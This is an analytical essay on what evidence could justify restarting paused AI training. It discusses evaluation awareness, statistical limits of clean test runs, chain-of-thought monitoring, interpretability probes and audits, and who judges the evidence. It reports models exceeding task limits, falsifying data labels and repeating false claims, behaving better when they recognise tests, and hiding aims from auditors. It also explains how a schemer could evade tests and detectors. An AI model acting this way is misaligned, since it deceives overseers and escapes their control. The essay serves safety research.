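Astra did better than Sol in the first four tests and much worse in the fifth. Both hacking tests were meant to show whether a model stuck on a hard problem would attack something outside its task, but a judge would have found OpenAI's results reassuring and the institute's alarming.

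Small changes to a test can also alter the result. OpenAI reports that in an earlier set of the institute's runs, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. This fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. The drop looks more like the behaviour of a model that interprets vague instructions too freely than of one with a hidden aim. But Astra often considered the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them.

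The case closest to scheming came from Apollo's research task, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, it repeated the false claims to a human or failed to correct them. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

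### What a clean record proves

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 runs and a rate of 0.1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent. An evaluator who has seen 3,000 clean runs can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same upper limit. Apollo's 20,000 runs put the rate in that setting below about 0.015 percent, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs.

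This limit applies to how often a model misbehaves, not to the chance that it is scheming. A model that schemed in one of every 2,000 runs would have a rate of only 0.05 percent, but it would still be a schemer. Over a million runs, it would scheme about 500 times.

The limit also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the situations that matter. Evaluators often repeat a few scenarios many times. If they run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model reacts to a given scenario the same way every time, the 3,000 runs amount to 30 observations. Thirty clean observations show only that the rate across such scenarios is below about 10 percent.

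Above all, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a scheming model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs it fails to recognise as tests provide any evidence of how it would otherwise behave.

| Share of 3,000 tests the model recognises | Informative runs | Highest rate of misconduct outside recognised tests, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
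| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Even the middle rows are optimistic, because they depend on the tests a model fails to recognise being a fair sample. If the model recognises the tests that offer opportunities for dangerous misconduct but not those that offer opportunities for trivial misconduct, the limit applies only to trivial misconduct.

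*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point formally. A model can behave differently in tests and real use if there is any reliable difference between them, such as tidier prompts, even if it cannot identify a test with certainty. This may be due to fragility in unfamiliar conditions rather than strategy, but the tests cannot distinguish the two. No finite set of such tests can therefore prove that a model is aligned. They can still provide useful evidence, because some schemers would recognise tests poorly and get caught.

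### How often models recognise tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure evaluation awareness. Evaluators can count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, or ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones. Counting mentions will miss a model that recognises a test without saying so. Asking shows whether the model can tell the transcripts apart, but not whether it was considering during a test that it might be in one.

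In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its testers or refused to continue about 13 percent of the time, far more often than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test. Later models show more awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models, and that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness that it did not always voice.

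Apollo found spoken awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6 percent at its maximum setting. These figures come from different tests and can't be combined into one trend, but the newer model had the higher rate in each comparison with an older one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay published by the company that he expects awareness to increase further.

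Anthropic suggested that recognising a test may simply remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. A model that behaves better in tests therefore isn't necessarily a schemer. Anthropic also found that when it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness does not account for all of a good result. But the reminder explanation only partly helps with an exit criterion, because if a model needs a reminder to behave well, its test results still overstate how well it behaves without one.

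Apollo had three days to test Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue any assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. An exit criterion that relies on an outside evaluator should state in advance what happens if the evaluator declines to give an assessment.

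Making tests more realistic may not stop models from recognising them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's case study, many of the risks that matter arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to models. Being given such a task is therefore good evidence of a test for any model that has this information, however realistic the details. A routine coding job is much easier to fake convincingly than an unguarded chance for the model to copy its own weights.

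### Reading the model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring could provide some of the evidence that behavioural tests lack, because it can show why a model behaved well. If a model declines to steal a password and writes in its reasoning that stealing would be wrong, that is better evidence than the refusal alone. Evaluators learn little from the test if the model writes instead that the password looks like bait. Written reasoning can also help them distinguish deliberate underperformance from lack of skill, which may look the same in the finished work.

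What a model writes is useful evidence only to the extent that it reflects what determines the model's behaviour. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested this by giving open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) misleading hints. The reasoning often admitted a hint's influence when the final answer did not. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4 percent of the admissions in the reasoning. But in 11.8 percent of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. These models had no evident motive to hide anything, so a scheming model might disclose less.

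OpenAI measures a model's monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, read the first model's reasoning, actions or both. The monitor answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint affected its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task, and researchers compare the monitor's answers with what they know to be true. Monitors reading only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra often wrote less and left out evidence the monitor needed. Monitors reading only the actions did somewhat better with Astra, but those reading both generally did worse.

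OpenAI also tested how well models could control their written reasoning when instructed to, for example, use only lowercase letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Following a harmless style instruction is not deception, but OpenAI tracks this ability because a model with that much control could more easily write reasoning meant to reassure its readers.

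Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which is the finding most relevant to restarting. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or punished the content of the reasoning to any significant degree, and it was still looking for the cause. A model's reasoning could therefore be informative when a run restarts but less so by the time it ends, even if the developer avoids the known mistake of training on that reasoning.

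OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the further decline in some tests. Pachocki has proposed a firmer arrangement, in which developers would agree not to exceed a measured level of progress until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

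The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should train models to reason informatively, just as they train them to behave well. Its method restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, in some cases because earlier training had penalised what a monitor saw. It also improved models whose reasoning had not declined. The method is promising for models that omit their reasons out of habit or for brevity. It's less clear that it would work on a schemer, which might learn to write fuller reasoning and still leave out its aim.

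For now, a plan to deceive written in a model's reasoning is strong evidence of scheming, since an honest model would rarely produce one. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence and does not prove honesty. It counts for even less as models rely less on written reasoning and gain more control over what they write.

### Tests built from real use

The most promising way to deal with evaluation awareness is to build tests from real work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI collected 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had Astra produce the next turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded Astra's conduct from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers acts a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Grade 4 covers acts that appear to belong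 to a broader misaligned plan, which is close to scheming.

Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, but neither received any at grade 4. By the rule for clean records, Astra's rate of grade 4 conduct on such tasks is below about 1 in 18,000, which still allows up to about 55 such acts in a million tasks. This bound assumes that the monitor would have recognised every such act.

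The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks. This was far less often than in Apollo's scenarios, but more often than the 0.76 percent in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or Sol mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags at grade 3 than Sol.

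This is better evidence than a set of obvious traps, but it has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI judged misconduct largely by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so some of the apparent improvement could be misconduct that went undetected. This problem is greater for subtle misconduct, since OpenAI's other tests suggest that the most destructive acts could be detected from the models' actions alone. Second, the tasks were ordinary engineering work, and a schemer waiting for a rare opportunity would find few of them worth the risk of getting caught.

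Developers can also review what a model did in real use. The model may have suspected a test there too, but its opportunities to misbehave were real. Incidents during tests can be similarly informative when a model reaches real systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

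A clean record from real use shows only that reviewers detected nothing. Suppose a developer finds no covert acts in 10 million real transcripts, but its reviewers would notice only 1 in 100 such acts. The review is then equivalent to a perfect inspection of 100,000 transcripts, which puts the rate below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, rather than the 3 in 10 million that perfect detection would give. Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting known examples among the transcripts, though a scheming model's covert acts may be harder to spot than the planted ones. The record also covers only the existing model, so it may not predict the behaviour of a model produced by further training.

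### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Suppose a test catches 30 percent of schemers, because the rest recognise it or wait to act, and 1 percent of honest models fail it through carelessness. A judge initially puts the chance that a model is scheming at 10 percent. If the model fails, that chance rises to 77 percent, but if it passes, the chance falls only to about 7 percent. Failing is stronger evidence than passing because honest models rarely fail, while schemers have reason to pass and usually can.

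A failed test justifies staying paused if it leaves more doubt about scheming than the criterion allows, even if it does not prove scheming. Evaluators should still look at why the model failed. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, Astra sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it knew to be fake, its failures would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. The institute was still investigating this. Until it has an answer, evaluators should give this explanation little weight, because other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

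The natural rule is to treat behavioural tests as a veto, so that any unexplained failure prolongs the pause and no number of passes is enough to end it. This rule can prolong the pause even when the model is honest. If an honest model has a 1 percent chance of failing each of 50 independent tests, it has about a 39 percent chance of failing at least one, and the pause would then continue unless someone could establish what caused the failure. Rerunning the test until the model passed would remove the veto, so the criterion should require an explanation that evaluators can check in some other way, for example by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

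## What interpretability could certify

A model can choose how it behaves in a test, so its behaviour is limited evidence of hidden aims. It should have less control over the computations that produce the behaviour, and interpretability is the study of those computations. Before a model writes a word, it processes its input through many layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. If the model declines to steal a password because it suspects a trap, the suspicion should leave a trace in the activations, even if the model writes only about ethics.

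Models have some control over their activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It counted to five while concepts such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" were active inside it. A model can therefore keep a concept active on request while doing something else. Its control was incomplete. When it failed to suppress a thought as instructed, the word "damn" appeared among its active concepts.

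Activations also show only what a model is computing when they are recorded. A schemer formatting a spreadsheet may have no reason to consider its hidden aim. The aim would then exist only in its weights, which are much harder to read. Evaluators therefore need to put the model in a situation where the aim would matter, such as a honeypot, and read its activations while it decides what to do.

### Probes

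A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Researchers can build one for deception in four steps:

1. Have the model produce some honest answers and some deceptive ones, for example by telling it to lie.
2. Record the activations at a chosen layer as it produces each answer.
3. Find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups.
4. Set an alarm threshold for that sum, high enough that ordinary text seldom exceeds it.

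In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained the probes on simple cases, such as answers the model gave when told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on more realistic ones, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses.

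At the top of that range, an honest response is 99 times as likely to pass the probe as a deceptive one. That is close to the factor of 111 needed to reduce the probability of scheming from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. But the figure applies to individual responses, and a scheming model can pass by telling the truth until it has a reason to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

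Probes take little enough compute to run constantly. The token-by-token classifiers in OpenAI's new monitoring system work on the same principle. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a million honest responses would produce 10,000 false alarms, so a developer needs a second stage that investigates flagged responses, as OpenAI has.

### Features

A probe finds only what its designers trained it to find. Other methods try to list the concepts a model uses without deciding in advance what to look for. This is difficult because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many unrelated ones (Amodei, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, 2025).

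Researchers separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time:

activations ≈ *a*₁ × pattern 1 + *a*₂ × pattern 2 + …, where almost every *a* is zero.

Each pattern is called a feature. Usually another AI model, sometimes a researcher, labels each feature by examining the texts that activate it. Researchers can then test the label by strengthening or weakening the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

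Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of them. It probably found the most common ones first, so it may have covered more than 3 percent of ordinary behaviour. But a scheming model's goal could be active too rarely to be among the features found.

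Gurnee and colleagues looked for a smaller set of concepts, those that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer they measured how small changes in the activations alter the model's later activations, just before it produces its output, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations).

A Jacobian lens multiplies new activations by *J*, a Jacobian averaged over many contexts, and converts the result into a ranked list of words those activations tend to make the model say. Because of the averaging, the list can include ideas that the model is using but does not go on to express.

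When the model recognised an alignment test, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared on the list. When the researchers removed those concepts from the model's activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that had not been visible before. They also examined two models trained to misbehave. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in one that catered to its graders' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one that wrote malicious code.

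When these concepts were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. If scheming requires such reasoning, a scheming model would find it hard to plan without leaving signs the lens could detect. The method is therefore a candidate to succeed chain-of-thought monitoring, and OpenAI's chief scientist wants such a successor as a milestone.

But most of a model's processing takes place outside this set. Deception that training had made habitual might need no deliberation. The lens is also approximate, and its basic form can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token.

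### Looking for a hidden goal

In an alignment audit, investigators combine several methods to find out what a model is hiding. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in its graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

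Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively. They could also search the training data, which included documents describing the biases. Nobody would have written a document describing the goal of a model that developed scheming on its own, so a real audit would probably be harder.

One model is also too few to estimate how often audits succeed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. One behaviour is secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is hiding messages about AI welfare in output when the model believes it is generating training data. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, using documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess.

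An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary conversation | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many automatically varied openings | 58.0% |
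| Having the model write the user's next message, with automatic variation | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with automatic variation | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examined the model's internals. Tools that examined internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession. Across all the tools, audits of the hardest group succeeded 22.2 percent of the time.

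Steering the models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. If evaluators get a suspected schemer to confess by altering its activations, the confession is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The agent also missed evidence its tools had found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have made the connection, so these results may understate what the tools can do.

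Internal evidence did help in some cases. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two of the text-only tools did slightly better, with 15. But in an earlier auditing game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

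### Internal evidence in 2026

Anthropic now uses these methods routinely before it releases a model. It used activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and graphs that trace how some features activate others to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the features for that model included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

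Internal evidence can reveal evaluation awareness that a model does not express. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from a behavioural audit. Occasionally it also considered how a grader would score its work, and even how to obscure what it had done. None of this appeared in its written reasoning, so a monitor that read only that reasoning would have missed it.

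Researchers can also suppress a model's representations of being tested during a test and see whether it behaves worse. With these suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in that model. In April 2026, suppression increased deception in Claude Opus 4.7 more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

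If a model behaves worse when evaluators suppress its awareness of being tested, it may have been behaving well for the testers. Or the intervention may have disturbed its activations and made it behave badly for some other reason, much as steering towards honesty produced false confessions. Evaluators can help separate these explanations by suppressing unrelated features just as strongly. If deception rises only when they suppress test awareness, the first explanation becomes more likely. That would still not prove scheming, because recognising a test may remind an honest model of its principles.

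A clean result under suppression is hard to interpret too, because the model may recognise the test through features the researchers did not find. Evaluators should therefore check that the suppressed model treats the situation as real, for example by asking it or using a separate probe.

Internal evidence can also show that a harmful act was not an innocent mistake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it was taking them. But a model that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its user's task may have no secret aim of its own.

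### A safety case built on features

One of Anthropic's hypothetical safety cases from 2024 shows how evidence from a model's internals could support a claim about sabotage. The developers would have to show only that nobody could build a scheming model that the features failed to expose, not that the features correctly describe the model's thinking. The table lists the main steps.

| Step | Hypothetical evidence | How it could fail |
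|---|---|---|
| Identify features linked to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans | A weaker model labels the features from every layer, and people check the ones that matter | Some features are missing, or are so subtle that only a potentially deceptive model could label them |
| Monitor those features in use, end any session that activates the most serious ones, and withdraw the model if this happens more than a handful of times | The most serious features are rarely active in harmless work | A feature for harmful plans is also active when the model writes about Voldemort |
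| Show that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test | Researchers strengthen a "truth" feature so that the model believes it is in unmonitored use, then offer it honeypots | The intervention makes the model behave strangely, or the model notices it |
| Show that the features would expose a scheming model | They are active in every harmful act by three model organisms, and deactivating them prevents the harm | Real schemers differ from the model organisms |

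Deactivating the features tests whether they help cause the harm. A feature might be active during deception only because deceptive texts tend to mention certain topics. If the deception continues after the feature is deactivated, monitoring that feature would offer little protection.

As a final check, one team would build misaligned models and another would try to catch them using the whole procedure. The first team would know the procedure but not the specific features, and it would have to explain how each flaw could plausibly arise in training. Without that rule, it could insert a flaw that appears only in response to one obscure phrase, which would make the test unrealistically difficult.

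Anthropic acknowledged that the rules would be hard to set. If the team looking for faults loses one round, improves its method and wins all the others, it may have succeeded, or may only have adapted to the kinds of models its opponents know how to build. Restarting the count with new model organisms after every miss could reduce this problem.

The choice of labelling model also matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) objects that the AI evaluators in that assessment came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Feature labels could have the same problem, and a shared hidden aim would be worse than a shared mistake. Anthropic's sketch requires a labelling model that has not triggered any of the tests for sabotage, but a model weak enough to meet that requirement may overlook subtle features in a much stronger one.

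Resuming training would change the model's internal representations, so the features may no longer mean the same thing after another month of reinforcement learning. The developer could repeat the whole procedure, including the tests on model organisms, at each checkpoint. This would be slow, but it would not require the features to remain stable.

### Amodei and Nanda

In his 2025 essay, Amodei proposed using interpretability as a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including deception and the pursuit of power. He wrote that testing a model for deceit through its behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, in that the answers may tell you something but are obviously unreliable. He bet strongly that interpretability could diagnose faults reliably within 5 to 10 years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. He set Anthropic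 a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He once shared Amodei's view and accepts that faking internal thoughts seems harder than faking behaviour, but he now thinks that view holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Finding evidence of deception is much easier than proving its absence. Nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model to be sure they had not missed something.

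One reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could get around the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for no more than about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda agreed in principle that a stricter kind of understanding might make the idea work, but doubted it was achievable.

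He suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he did not expect any current approach to achieve that for superintelligence. But he expected less advanced systems to be far easier to evaluate, and a restart in the near future would involve such systems. He wanted to combine interpretability with other methods because it could catch problems they miss.

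A third reader pointed out that companies work much harder on what their commercial models say than researchers do on the outputs of model organisms. Methods that rely on outputs may therefore do worse on commercial models, where internal evidence may be comparatively more useful than *AuditBench* suggests.

Nanda later became more sceptical of the field's grander aims. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that he considers the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead. But Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team now favours doing research it can test on practical tasks over seeking a complete understanding of models. He cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

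Anthropic's recent practice is closer to Nanda's position than Amodei's essay might suggest. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts its analysis of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Interpretability is used there to check other evidence, much as Nanda recommends. The goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 still looks distant, given how often the audits in *AuditBench* failed to find faults that researchers had planted.

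Nanda's argument is stronger if the restart decision is made now. Evidence from a model's internals can strengthen a safety case, but a scan that finds no scheming should not be enough to end a pause. Amodei may still be right about what the field can achieve in 5 to 10 years, and a longer pause would give the field more of that time.

### How many schemers an audit would have to catch

An audit needs a known error rate to certify a model. Suppose an audit passes 95 percent of honest models. For a pass to supply the factor of 111, the audit must miss at most about 0.86 percent of schemers (95 ÷ 111).

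Developers can estimate the miss rate only with model organisms, because nobody has a collection of natural schemers. The calculation is the same as for clean test runs. At a miss rate of 0.86 percent, the audit would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching 350 model organisms in a row, so it must catch about 350 without a miss for the developer to be 95 percent confident that the rate is low enough.

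| Model organisms caught, with no misses | Highest miss rate, at 95% confidence | Strength of a pass at that miss rate | A 10% probability of scheming falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.5 times | 6.9% |
| 14 | 19% | 4.9 times | 2.2% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 18 times | 0.6% |
| 350 | 0.85% | 111 times | 0.1% |

The first row matches the three model organisms in Anthropic's sketch, and shows why the sketch also needed its contest between teams. The third row applies to a perfect result on a benchmark the size of *AuditBench*. But the 56 models in *AuditBench* share 14 behaviours, so if an audit always catches or always misses a given behaviour, the second row is the fairer estimate.

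A single miss would raise the number needed from about 350 to about 550. A judge could use a less demanding standard than 95 percent confidence. If the judge started by treating every miss rate as equally likely, and used the average estimate instead of the upper limit, about 115 successes would be enough.

Actual audits are far from this standard. With the best tool in *AuditBench*, the agent missed the hidden behaviour 42 percent of the time. If 95 percent of honest models passed the same audit, a pass would reduce the probability of scheming only from 10 percent to about 4.7 percent. This comparison is rough because the agent's task differed from an audit for scheming. It was harder in that the agent had to identify one unknown behaviour among many possible ones, whereas auditors looking for a schemer would have a better idea of what to look for. It was easier in that the agent could make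 ten guesses and every model it examined had a hidden behaviour.

All the models in the benchmark had hidden behaviours, so it also doesn't show how often an auditor would accuse an honest model. That rate is difficult to measure for the leading models because nobody knows for certain that any of them is honest. Developers could measure it on older models that are too weak to scheme, but the rate might be different for stronger models.

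Even 350 successes show only that the audit catches schemers like the model organisms in the sample, which may differ from natural schemers. If more than about 1 in 117 natural schemers were of a kind that always escaped the audit, the miss rate would be too high, however many model organisms the auditors had caught.

Planted faults may well be easier to find than faults that develop over a long training run. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, whereas a fault that developed over a long run might be spread more widely. Their models also often confessed to the planted faults until the researchers trained them not to.

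Developers could make the sample more realistic by starting from the model under suspicion and creating faults in many different ways. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 flawed environments came closer to a natural fault than one trained on documents describing a secret behaviour, because it learned to misbehave from actual rewards during training. But it recklessly pursued high scores, and researchers don't know how to produce a model that has acquired its own long-term aim and decided to hide it. Until they do, nobody can check whether their model organisms resemble natural schemers.

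The audit does not have to provide all the evidence. Suppose behavioural tests had already cut the odds that the model was a schemer by a factor of five. The audit would then need to provide a factor of only about 22, which would take about 70 model organisms with no misses. If tested containment reduced the required factor to 11, as in the earlier example, about 34 would be enough. A large developer could realistically test that many, but the numbers hold only if the audit does not fail for the same reasons as the other evidence. If a schemer can pass both the behavioural tests and the audit by not thinking about its aim, multiplying the two factors will overstate the evidence.

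### Training against a detector

Amodei compares using interpretability to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing treatment and scanning again. But training may adapt a model to a detector, whereas a disease does not adapt to the scanner. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, training will favour any change that avoids the penalty, including one that leaves the deception in place but changes its pattern of activations. A probe computes only one weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in a layer, so it could miss deception that takes a different pattern.

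Training against an audit can make a pass much weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose an audit passes 95 percent of honest models and 0.8 percent of schemers, so an honest model is about 119 times as likely to pass as a schemer. If a developer then trains against the audit until 60 percent of the remaining schemers can pass it, that ratio falls to about 1.6. A pass would then reduce a 10 percent probability of scheming only to about 6.6 percent. The training might also have made scheming rarer, but the developer could no longer use the audit to tell whether it had.

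In its sketch, Anthropic keeps its features out of training and considers it implausible that the early models it covers could learn to hide their activations without feedback from a detector. Developers should now test that assumption, because Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can already partly control its internal concepts when told to.

A developer can weaken a detector without using it as a reward. Suppose the developer's training method always produces schemers, and the developer keeps making new versions until one passes the audit. If each version independently has a 0.8 percent chance of passing, there is about a 15 percent chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. If the case for restarting included only that version, reviewers would not see the earlier failures. Developers should report every version they audited and treat repeated failures as evidence about the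 training method.

Ordinary training on text can also change a detector's readings. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside it. When the researchers removed those concepts, most of the improvement disappeared, so the concepts were affecting the model's behaviour. But training can activate reassuring concepts even when nobody penalises the model based on a detector's output, and evaluators would need a similar removal test before counting them as evidence of honesty.

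Despite these risks, developers shouldn't rule out training with detectors, because it may make models safer. But they should reserve other detectors for the safety case and keep those detectors' results away from the people who choose training methods. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues in part that there was little risk from contamination or from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A developer could support the same claim in a restart case with records of who used each detector and how often.

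A reserved detector may still fail if it relies on the same internal pattern as a detector used in training. Developers can test for this by taking model organisms that both detectors catch, training them against the non-reserved detector until it no longer catches them, and checking whether the reserved one still does.

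## Who judges the evidence

Behavioural tests and readings of a model's internals both need interpretation, so the decision to end a pause depends partly on who interprets them. A judge needs access to the evidence, the skill to understand it, independence from those who gain from a restart, and the power to block one. The table compares the main candidates as they stood in late 2026.

| Judge | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to refuse a restart |
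|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety board | Everything the company has | Depends on the staff whose work it reviews | Low | Full |
| Outside evaluators (METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research) | Whatever the developer grants, often for days or weeks | High, but few people | No stake in the result, but the developer can choose someone else | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, with exceptions | High, and it grows with time inside the company | Chosen by the developer | None |
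| State institutes (UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI) | Voluntary agreements | High in security testing | Independent of developers, less so of ministers | None |
| Licensed auditors | Set by law | Largely untested | Licensed by the state but hired by the developer | Can report that safeguards are inadequate |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand information and test models | Growing, with outside help | High | Can keep a model off the European market |
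| An international panel | Would depend on a treaty | Could draw on experts from many countries | Could balance rival governments | Would depend on a treaty |

### What each candidate lacks

A developer's board has the most access and the most power. OpenAI's board, for example, has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release, and a board could use similar authority over a training run. But directors depend on reports from the staff they are supposed to check, and a refusal costs their own company money. Amodei promised to stop if nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time, or to stop once he has.

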